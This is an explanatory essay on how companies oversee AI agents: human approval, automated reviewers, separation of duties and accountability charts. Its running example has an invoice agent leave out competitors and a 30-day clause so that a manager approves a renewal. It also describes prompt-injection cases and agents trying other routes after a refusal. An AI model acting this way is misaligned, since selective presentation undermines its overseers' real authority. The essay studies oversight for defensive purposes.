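Suppose the $1,200 renewal led the company to require the finance manager's consent for any new contract. A year later, the signing service is about to lapse again.

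1. The agent reads the vendor's reminder, the contract file and two competitors' price lists.
2. It selects what to show the manager. It leaves out the competitors, and a clause that keeps the service running for 30 days after the contract ends.
3. It writes a summary: "Document signing expires tonight. Invoice processing depends on it."
4. It proposes a default, which is to renew for a year at $1,200, and highlights the "Approve" button.
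5. The manager has eleven other requests waiting. She approves.

The contract does end tonight, and this time the manager, who has the authority to sign it, has agreed. But the urgency came from the vendor's email, and she never learned that she had 30 days or that the vendor had competitors. An integrity label could show that the email influenced the agent's proposal, but the payment service acts on the manager's approval, which it treats as trusted.

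An approver's consent to a renewal is an independent decision if she would have refused a bad one. To do that, she needs some knowledge that the agent did not select for her, such as the company's plan to replace the service in the spring. She also needs time to use that knowledge and a way to refuse without bringing her department to a halt. If she would have approved whatever the agent recommended, she only repeated its decision. An observer can't distinguish these cases from one approval, because a careful approver also says yes to good proposals.

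### Who really decides?

Economists have studied the same problem between bosses and subordinates. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The finance manager has formal authority over contracts, but whether she also has real authority depends on what she knows.

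In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. Some would do serious harm, so neither would pick one at random. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate then decides how much of what he has learned to reveal. If the boss has learned the values, she picks her favourite, whatever he proposed. If she hasn't, she approves his proposal, because on average it benefits her and she has no better information. He then has real authority, although she could have overruled him.

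The boss's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the value to her of the best project, E is her chance of learning the values, e is the subordinate's chance, α is the share of B that she can expect from his favourite project, and g(E) is what her investigation costs.

In a simple case, the best signing contract on the market would be worth $1,000 to the finance manager's company. The agent has a 90% chance of finding out what the contracts are worth, and the one it prefers is worth, on average, 80% as much as the best. The manager could compare the contracts herself, which would take $400 worth of her time and have a 90% chance of success.

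- Approve without checking: 0.9 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $720
- Check first: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $720 − $400 = $572

She does better by approving whatever the agent recommends. Checking would improve the outcome by $252 on average, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that. Other numbers give other answers:

| Change to the case | Approve without checking | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| None | $720 | $572 |
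| Best contract is worth $10,000 | $7,200 | $9,320 |
| Agent's favourite is worth 40% of the best | $360 | $536 |
| Checking costs $100 | $720 | $872 |

A manager who rubber-stamps proposals is not necessarily lazy. Aghion and Tirole show how she can lose real authority even if the rules stay the same. If she has too many decisions to make, or too little time for each, checking each proposal becomes harder, and she approves more that she would have rejected if she had checked them. An agent that sends her eleven urgent requests has this effect even if it doesn't intend to.

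The basic model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never harms the boss, so she loses nothing by approving it blindly. That assumption fits AI agents badly. Suppose one recommendation in fifty comes from a prompt injection and costs the company $50,000. The average recommendation is then worth 0.98 × $800 − 0.02 × $50,000 = −$216, so a manager who can't check the recommendations should refuse them all.

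Aghion and Tirole consider a similar case in a footnote. If one of the plausible projects is harmful, the uninformed boss should approve only after seeing information that rules that project out. The information has to be "hard", meaning she can verify it immediately, without effort or expense. The agent's summary is "soft" because she can only take it as a suggestion. A purchase order that the payment service itself retrieves is much closer to hard information.

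In the model, bosses also have a reason to check less, because a subordinate investigates more thoroughly if he expects to get his way. This probably doesn't apply to the invoice agent, since there is no obvious reason it would compare contracts less carefully after the manager overrules it.

### Is a person indispensable?

Despite these problems, most of the agent products Wang and colleagues surveyed relied on people. The survey covers 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026.

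| Mechanism | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope, such as permitted directories | 4 | 16 |
| Approval while the agent runs | 5 | 15 |
| Policies that users write | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data | 8 | 0 |
| Automated checks of actions against the user's intent | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is indispensable. People's requests are imprecise, which makes them a poor standard for checking an agent's actions. Some of the missing information is known only to the user, so no model can supply it, however capable it is. Injected text that manipulates one language model can also manipulate another that guards it. Rules and approvals let users state directly what they want, which a model would otherwise have to infer. Experienced companies that build agents had also kept people involved.

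The point about missing information is the strongest. No model could account for the manager's plan to drop the signing service unless somebody had told it about the plan or written the plan down. This is a reason for the agent to ask her a question, but not a reason to make her approve every action. The claim that people express their wishes reliably is harder to accept, because someone who writes an imprecise request can also write an imprecise policy.

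The argument from industry practice is weaker now, because the survey's finding of no automated checks of intent is out of date. In April 2026, OpenAI released a feature for its coding agent Codex in which a second agent decides whether the first may act outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often as a result. OpenAI describes the feature in its documentation as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. In August, Anthropic went further and made a similar automated check the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on its individual and team plans.

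Others would rely less on a person's or a model's judgment at the moment of action and more on deterministic enforcement outside the conversation. This means fixed rules in the payment service, the sandbox or the network that give the same result whatever the agent has read or written. Anthropic (2026) presents much of this argument in a submission to NIST, though it would keep other safeguards as well. If an agent follows an injected instruction, the damage depends on what its environment lets it do, so the same mistake does far more harm when the agent can reach stored credentials than when it is confined to a tight sandbox.

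*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for this. It presents a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that would break the user's original restrictions. Two small open models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs without the monitor, and in 6 and 7 with it. Nobody had to approve anything. With the monitor, each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The monitor needs complete records, however. When some were missing and it blocked everything it couldn't verify, only 76.7% of legitimate runs finished.

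The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Wang and colleagues count writing policies and setting limits as human participation. Someone has to decide that new contracts need the manager's consent before a payment service can enforce that rule. The positions still differ on how much people should decide in advance and how much at the moment of action.

People may not decide in advance even when they can. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve each action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set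 standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Approve everything | Model refers some | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved, when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its members had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then mostly said yes when asked. Even for private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Choosing "never" there would have blocked only unrequested actions, though they couldn't have known that when they set the rule. The experiment also involved no real money or data. Still, participants in all three groups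 reported feeling highly in control, so a company shouldn't judge its approval process by asking approvers whether they feel in control.

### How people answer prompts

Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, or 97%, according to its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are safe, so these rates don't by themselves show that nobody reads the prompts, though people often cite them as proof. The useful measure is what approvers do with bad requests. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests that reach it, yet it denied 90.3% of the overreaching actions in a synthetic test.

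Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command at a permission prompt. Its 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused.

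Anthropic sells the product that this result favours. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a finance manager does, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Even so, people who approve 86% of dangerous commands add very little protection, and their behaviour would have to change a lot to reverse the comparison.

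Part of the explanation is consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop judging them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which criminals who have stolen a password keep sending login notifications to the owner's phone until he accepts one. It warns that reflexive approval also undermines accountability, because the log then names a person as the source of a decision she hardly made.

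Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, as Aghion and Tirole's model would suggest, or if they viewed AI more favourably. The same report adds that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

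Many prompts also give people little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves any code inside that file.

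Companies should be careful about what they infer from a history of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Wang and colleagues mention a system that predicts users' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which they hope could help with drafting policies. But if users made those decisions without thinking, the draft policies would repeat them.

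### Can an agent talk its approver round?

So far the agent has influenced the manager only by selecting information and choosing how to present it. It could also argue for renewal. If she asks why she should renew and the agent gives her a determined sales pitch, she may have no view of her own on signing services to weigh against it, and no other source. But the agent can get her approval without changing her mind, just by leaving out the 30-day clause.

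Anthropic designed its automated approver so that the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. The approver, a classifier, sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might claim, for example, that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. It also doesn't see the results of the agent's tools, which keeps out most injected text. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. Human approvers, by contrast, usually read mainly the agent's explanation.

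### Fewer prompts, or one plan

The most obvious remedy for consent fatigue is to ask only about risky actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how few requests can then reach a person, using 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those seven denials, Codex found a safer way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

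The drawback is that the reviewer determines what people never see. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which someone could mislead it, and they don't expect such a system ever to give deterministic guarantees. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" the code does not authorize the agent to overwrite the code's history. The invoice agent made a similar mistake when it treated "pay the invoices" as permission to renew a contract.

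Fewer prompts also don't guarantee better answers. In Yan's experiment, the model referred ten actions to the participants, including all seven that were unrequested. They approved 46.1% of those seven, compared with 40.3% in the group asked about all eighteen actions. Eighteen may be too few to cause fatigue, so reducing prompts could help more over a working day. But people who don't know why an action is risky will probably approve it even if it is the only one they see.

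A company can instead have people approve a whole plan before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections surely concern the approach rather than security, but they still show that people read plans and disagree with them. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. For the invoice agent, a plan might be to pay fourteen listed invoices, $38,200 in total, and sign nothing. The manager can compare that with her budget in a minute.

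As Anthropic points out in its submission to NIST, plans help only if they are short enough to read. The system must also hold the agent to the plan. If the agent changes an amount or a recipient after the manager approves the plan, her approval should no longer count.

Agents often respond to a refusal by trying another route, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the manager rejects the $1,200 renewal, the agent might reasonably try a monthly subscription at $110. She needs to be able to refuse any new signing contract, and the payment service has to enforce that refusal.

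### Showing the approver what happened

Approvers can judge a request better if the facts come from the systems that hold them and not from the agent. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

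Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Adds exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Adds the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
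| Same facts, linked into one stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. A monitor supplied this information from its own records, and volunteers could open the entries behind it. The screen did not indicate whether the action broke the rules.

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. The final step, from the log to the linked version, may also have helped, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 points has an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The two screens had the same result on violations that depended on several earlier steps, with people approving seven of 30 on each. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than any real approver would see, and people who rarely see a bad request tend to become less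 watchful.

Approvers were 1.7 times as likely to approve a legitimate request as an unsafe one with the short description, and 3.5 times as likely with the linked facts. The linked facts therefore made an approval better evidence that a request was safe, but approval was still too weak to be the only protection for a large payment. A second approver who sees the same screen may well make the same mistake.

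For the renewal, this kind of screen would take the price and the 30-day clause from the contract file, and the manager's rule about new contracts from wherever she wrote it. The agent could still add its recommendation, preferably below the facts and marked as its own. This removes much of the agent's control over what she sees, though somebody still has to choose which facts matter. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident but wrong summary from the monitor just as they would one from the agent.

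### Acting first and undoing later

If the company can reverse an action cheaply, it may not need to approve it beforehand. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead with a project and the manager can stop it later, at a cost. She will stop it only if it is bad enough to justify that cost. If it costs $300 to cancel a signing contract, she will keep one that is $200 worse than the best and cancel one that is $500 worse. She therefore keeps more real authority when the company makes cancellation cheaper.

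*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can cancel, and a chance to undo them afterwards. Some experienced users already work in roughly this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupt the agent more often.

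Letting an agent act and notifying the manager, instead of waiting for her consent, works only if someone notices a problem in time, and an approver who doesn't read prompts may not read notifications either. The action must also be reversible. A company may never recover a payment to a fraudster, and it can't take back prices it has disclosed to a competitor. An agent could reasonably sign a contract with a 14-day right to cancel and notify the manager, but it should wait for her consent before signing a three-year contract without that right.

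## Requiring more than one actor to decide

A single approver can be careless, dishonest or misled by an agent. Long before they used computers, companies protected payments by dividing the work so that no one person could complete every step. This is called separation of duties, and auditors commonly require it. It fails if the actors conspire or all make the same mistake, and both are harder to rule out when some of them are AI agents.

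### Certified procedures and different people

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson built a security model around the rule that more than one person must be involved, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military security concentrated on keeping secrets, while companies worried more about fraud and error in their records.

They call the important records, such as the payee list and the ledger, constrained data. People can change these records only through certified procedures, which someone has checked to ensure they always leave the records consistent. For example, a procedure for paying an invoice must reduce the bank balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount. The system keeps a list of which person may run which procedure on which records. An invoice that arrives from outside is unconstrained data, and a certified procedure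 must accept or reject it before it can affect the ledger. This check is an early form of endorsement.

Certified procedures keep the records consistent with each other, but they don't ensure that the records match reality. Someone who could perform every step of a purchase could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrived, and the accounts would still balance. Clark and Wilson therefore divide a purchase into four steps: authorizing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorizing the payment. If a different person performs each step, the records should match reality unless some of those people conspire. Clark and Wilson also suggest choosing the people for a task at random, so that conspirators can't count on working together.

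### Static separation, dynamic separation and k of n

A company can require several people in different ways. For a new supplier and its first invoice, the rules might be:

| Rule | Adding the supplier | Approving the invoice | Releasing the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static separation | Purchasing staff only | Finance managers only | Treasury staff only |
| Dynamic separation | Anyone in the finance team | Anyone in the team who didn't add this supplier | Anyone in the team who did neither earlier step |
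| Approval by k of n | Two of four managers | Two of four managers | Two of four managers |

A company can check static separation before making any payments by looking for people who hold two conflicting rights. However, the rule prevents a treasury employee from ever approving an invoice, even when she would have no other part in the payment.

Dynamic separation lets people switch roles from one payment to the next, but the system has to remember who did what. Someone who added a false supplier in January could approve its invoice in November, so the system has to keep a history for each supplier as well as each payment. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic policy from real business that mechanisms built to the US government's security criteria could not enforce on their own. They also describe a widely used product for financial transactions that enforced a sensible policy, including separation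 of duties, but met neither those criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n actors must approve the same decision, instead of each doing a different part of the work. If any two of four managers can approve a payment, the company can still pay when the other two are on holiday. But the same two managers could carry out every step of a payment, and both may rely on the same misleading summary. A company can combine shared approval with divided work, for instance by requiring two managers to confirm a new supplier's bank details and a third person to release the money.

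### When nobody may finish the task

Each added rule makes it more likely that the company has nobody left who may take the next step. Suppose three people have these permissions, and a different person must take each step:

| | Add supplier | Approve invoice | Release payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | yes | | |
| Finance manager | yes | yes | yes |
| Treasurer | | | yes |

The permissions alone allow four ways to assign the steps, but only one uses three different people: the clerk adds the supplier, the manager approves the invoice and the treasurer releases the payment. If any of them is away, the process cannot be completed. It can also get stuck even when all three are at work. If the manager adds a supplier, which her permissions allow, nobody else can approve its invoice.

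Computer scientists call this the workflow satisfiability problem. In the notation of *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016), a company has users U, steps S, a relation A that lists who may take which step, and constraints C. A plan π assigns a user to each step. It is valid if A permits every assignment and all the constraints hold. Separation of two steps s and s′ is the constraint

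π(s) ≠ π(s′)

and the question is whether any valid plan exists. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, point out two uses for an algorithm that answers it. A company can test its rules before adopting them, and a reference monitor can test each step as people work. In the example, the monitor would stop the manager from adding the supplier because the remaining steps would then have no valid plan.

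Qihua Wang and Ninghui Li showed that the problem is NP-hard even if the only constraints are separation rules, so no known method solves every large case quickly. According to *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013), their proof used graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. The steps are the points, the employees are the colours, and each separation rule links two steps. Wang and Li also found that the difficulty comes from the number of steps, not the number of employees. With k steps and a problem of size n, an algorithm can finish in time proportional to f(k) × nᵈ, where d is a constant and only f grows very rapidly. Most business processes have few steps, so even a very large company can usually get an answer.

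An arrangement that is valid on paper may still stall when one person is ill. Staff who can't finish a payment may borrow a colleague's login, a covert work system of the kind Woods describes. The company might also be tempted to give the absent person's step to an AI agent.

### Can an agent be the second actor?

Whether a second actor adds a check depends first on whom the agent acts for. If a clerk adds a supplier and tells her agent to approve the invoice, the log shows two actors, but the clerk controlled both steps. For separation of duties, her agent has to count as her. If the token for each step identifies the person behind it, the payment service can enforce this by refusing any pair of tokens that identifies the same person.

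If the second agent works for the finance manager, the clerk can't give it orders, but it may still miss whatever the first agent missed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with security experts, argues that using agents for both an action and its review is a weaker check than using two people. Approval by several parties works because the reviewers know different things and make fairly uncorrelated mistakes. Agents trained on similar data probably have the same blind spots, and one malicious input may fool them all.

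A formula shows how much this matters. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of bad payments that each reviewer misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each reviewer misses 5%, this is 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ. For 10,000 bad payments:

| Correlation | Both miss | Bad payments that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 25 |
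| 0.26 | 1.5% | 149 |
| 0.36 | 2.0% | 196 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 263 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 5% | 500 |

One reviewer alone would let 500 through. Adding a second reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 would roughly halve that number, while adding an independent one would cut it to 25.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The formula and the correlations in the middle rows come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026). They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families.

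However, pairing models from different families barely reduced their joint mistakes. With these classifiers, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues attribute only about half of the joint mistakes to correlation. Each model made so many mistakes that the rest would have coincided by chance.

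That explanation suggests diversity could matter more among accurate reviewers. If two reviewers each miss only 5%, a correlation of 0.26 between their misses accounts for more than four-fifths of their joint misses. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of several hundred models, found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

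Adding more reviewers doesn't get around the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If the average correlation between k judges is φ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18, and with that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

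Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth four to six independent votes. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing answers at random from a pool of 100 people, which ignores any tendency of particular people to err together. The sentences were also ambiguous, and even the best model disagreed with the human majority on 28% of them.

Correlations between pairs can understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of the maths problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Only 17 problems defeated every model, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A company that requires three or four agents to approve a payment still risks having all of them approve the same bad one.

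In some jobs, the bigger problem is that each reviewer is unreliable. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten current models reviewed finished code, half of it wrong, and judged it correctly 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected about half of the correct code. These were hard cases, because the agents that wrote the code had already tested it and considered it finished. Still, two reviewers who each miss 80% of errors would both miss 64% of them even if their mistakes were independent.

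### What can restore some independence

A company can use a different model for the second reviewer, give it different information, or replace it with a fixed check, rather than use two copies of the same reviewer.

Using a different model for the second review helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's top model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so that model may just be a better reviewer. A cheaper model from a third company was no better than the original.

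Giving each actor different information seems to help more. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, simulated changes to company systems that were often unsafe because the data was out of date. For example, an old copy of a record might still show an approval that someone had withdrawn. Two checks had to approve each change, and the first always read a copy that could be out of date.

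| Second check | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

The benchmark favours independent sources because Zheng and colleagues built it around faults in the data. The models were also small. The benefit disappeared in a further test with questions about financial tables. One model rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more unsafe answers with the independent source than with the shared one. A second source is useful only if the reviewer can understand it.

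Fixed checks did best in 216 trials on a real database. A check of all the safety conditions, made as part of the change itself, let no unsafe change through. In 36 of the trials, another program altered the data after the review but before the change took effect, and every method that relied only on reviewers let the same twelve unsafe changes through. A supplier's bank details could change between approval and payment in the same way.

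The fixed check succeeded because the database could test every condition. A version that didn't cover approvals allowed unsafe changes in 13% of trials. For the invoice agent, a fixed check could compare each payment with the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's registered account, but it couldn't judge whether to renew the signing service for another year.

Gekker and colleagues likewise recommend fixed limits in hardware, human review, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system obeys a rule. However, a finance manager who reads only the agent's summary provides little independent review.

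A second review also has to take place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes requiring a system to show that the reviewer received all the material, returned a usable answer and came from a different provider. When Song checked the experiment's records, 14 reviews that had crashed or returned unreadable output had been recorded as finding no errors. A payment system with the same fault would count a crashed review as an approval.

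### More approval for riskier changes

Microsoft uses several of these ideas to control agents that help run its cloud networks. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe three levels of access:

| Level | Lasts | Used for | What agents may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Indefinitely | Reading and diagnosis | Read |
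| Temporary elevated access | Up to 8 hours | Configuration changes | Act only through a playbook |
| Approval by several parties | One operation | Changes to production systems | Cannot start a request |

A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested, much like one of Clark and Wilson's certified procedures. An agent can diagnose a fault and pass the repair to a playbook, but it can't invent its own repair or exceed the permissions of the person it works for.

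Malik and colleagues bar agents from starting a request for approval by several parties, on the grounds that unpredictable actors should never authorize their own risky operations. That reason is incomplete, because an agent that requests approval does not grant it, and the approvers could still refuse. The ban may help in another way. A person who has to make the request on the agent's recommendation has a chance to notice a mistake, though she might just copy the recommendation. The extra step also limits the number of requests that tired approvers see.

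The system had run for eight months, with more than 20 agents, over 60 playbooks and 123 human users. Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized changes and say that the system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. It refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. They also found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set, apparently because they hallucinated abilities they didn't have.

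The clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds. The rules bar agents from directly changing the core platform and network devices, which partly explains why there were no unauthorized changes to them. Agents can still cause changes through playbooks, and a badly chosen repair would count as authorized, as the $1,200 renewal would. The amount of activity is also unclear, because the paper reports thousands of operations a day in its summary but 450 in its table of results.

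Malik and colleagues don't report how many requests people made, how many approvers each request needed or how often anyone refused, so readers can't tell whether a second approver ever stopped a bad change.

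## How organizations assign authority and ownership

Requiring approval from several people protects a company only if the company has decided who those people are, how much each may commit, and who answers for the result. Companies settled these questions for their staff long before they had AI agents, but mostly in documents that their software doesn't use. For example, a finance manager's right to sign contracts may be recorded only in a spreadsheet on the legal department's shared drive, where the payment service can't check it.

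### A schedule of who may commit how much

A delegation-of-authority schedule lists the kinds of commitment a company makes, who may make each one, and up to what amount. The board usually approves it. For the invoice company, with a column added for the agent, it might look like this:

| Decision | AI agent | Clerk | Finance manager | Chief financial officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice that matches a purchase order | Up to $5,000 each, $20,000 a day | Up to $5,000 each | Any amount | Any amount |
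| Pay an invoice without a purchase order | No | No | Up to $10,000 | Any amount |
| Sign or renew a contract | No | No | Up to $25,000 in total | Up to $500,000 in total |
| Change the agent's limits | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The $1,200 renewal fails on two rows because it had no purchase order and renewed a contract. The finance manager couldn't sign a three-year contract at $10,000 a year either. The first payment is well within her limit, but the limit applies to the commitment "in total", which is $30,000.

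The schedule establishes authority but doesn't set permissions, so the agent's login may still allow actions that the schedule rules out. A company can look for such gaps by using the agent's login on a test system to try each action marked "No" in the agent's column. Trying a renewal this way would have exposed the gap in this case within minutes.

The agent has no say over its own limits, a rule that *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) treats as essential. The people accountable for the agent should decide in advance which actions it can reverse, which need review and which nobody may delegate to it. Dykstra would also narrow an agent's authority when the evidence behind its actions weakens. For example, whenever the provider replaces the model, the company might cut the daily limit from $20,000 to $5,000 until staff have tested the new one.

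### Doing the work and answering for it

An authority schedule shows who may decide, but not who does the work or who has to explain it afterwards. Many companies record these roles in a RACI chart, which marks who does the work (R, responsible), who answers for the result (A, accountable), who gives advice (C, consulted) and who is kept up to date (I, informed). Several actors can share the work, but each task should have exactly one A.

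| Task | AI agent | Clerk | Finance manager | Security lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which invoices to pay | C | R, A | I | |
| Pay matched invoices up to $5,000 | R | I | A | |
| Approve larger payments | C | | R, A | |
| Sign or renew a contract | C | I | R, A | |
| Set the agent's limits | | C | R, A | C |
| Stop the agent in an emergency | | R | I | R, A |

The clerk answers for choosing the invoices but not for the agent's payments, because she can't change the agent's permissions or see a payment before it goes out. The finance manager can change the limits, so accountability for the payments belongs with her. If the company let the clerk preview each batch and hold it back, that accountability could reasonably move to the clerk.

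Giving the agent an R is accurate because it makes the payments, but giving it an A would be a mistake. Whoever answers for a task has to explain what happened, face consequences if the explanation is poor, and be able to change how the work is done. The agent can write an explanation, but Dykstra points out that it may not match the process that produced the action. Nobody can impose a consequence on the agent, and letting it change its own controls would defeat their purpose. If the agent had the A, the finance manager could truthfully tell the directors that she didn't have to explain the payments, and they would have nobody else to ask.

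RACI charts record influence poorly. "Consulted" covers people whose advice the decision-maker wants, so the vendor whose reminder prompted the renewal has no letter. The agent's C for contracts also understates its role if the manager approves whatever it recommends, because the agent then has most of the real authority while she keeps the formal authority.

One person can also be accountable for too many agents. Someone who answers for forty probably isn't supervising any of them closely. OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory that lists each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, and what it can reach and do. Companies could sort that inventory by owner to find people who are responsible for too many agents.

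### Internal control and the three lines

Accountants treat schedules and charts as parts of internal control, the arrangements that give a company reasonable assurance that its accounts are right and its rules work. COSO, a committee of US accounting and finance associations, published the usual framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. The framework has five components. The schedule belongs to the control environment, which also includes whether senior managers take the schedule seriously. Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, such as the agent acting on a forged invoice. The $5,000 limit is a control activity. Information and communication covers whether the finance manager hears about an expiring contract in time, and monitoring covers whether anyone checks that the limit still works. Under one of the framework's principles, the organization holds *individuals* accountable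 for their part in internal control, so software cannot be listed in the A column.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, applies to companies listed in the United States. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's financial reports and accept responsibility for the controls behind them. Management must assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give a separate opinion on them. The Act doesn't stop an AI agent from paying invoices, but if the agent handles enough money to affect the accounts, its limits and tests become part of the controls for which the two officers are responsible.

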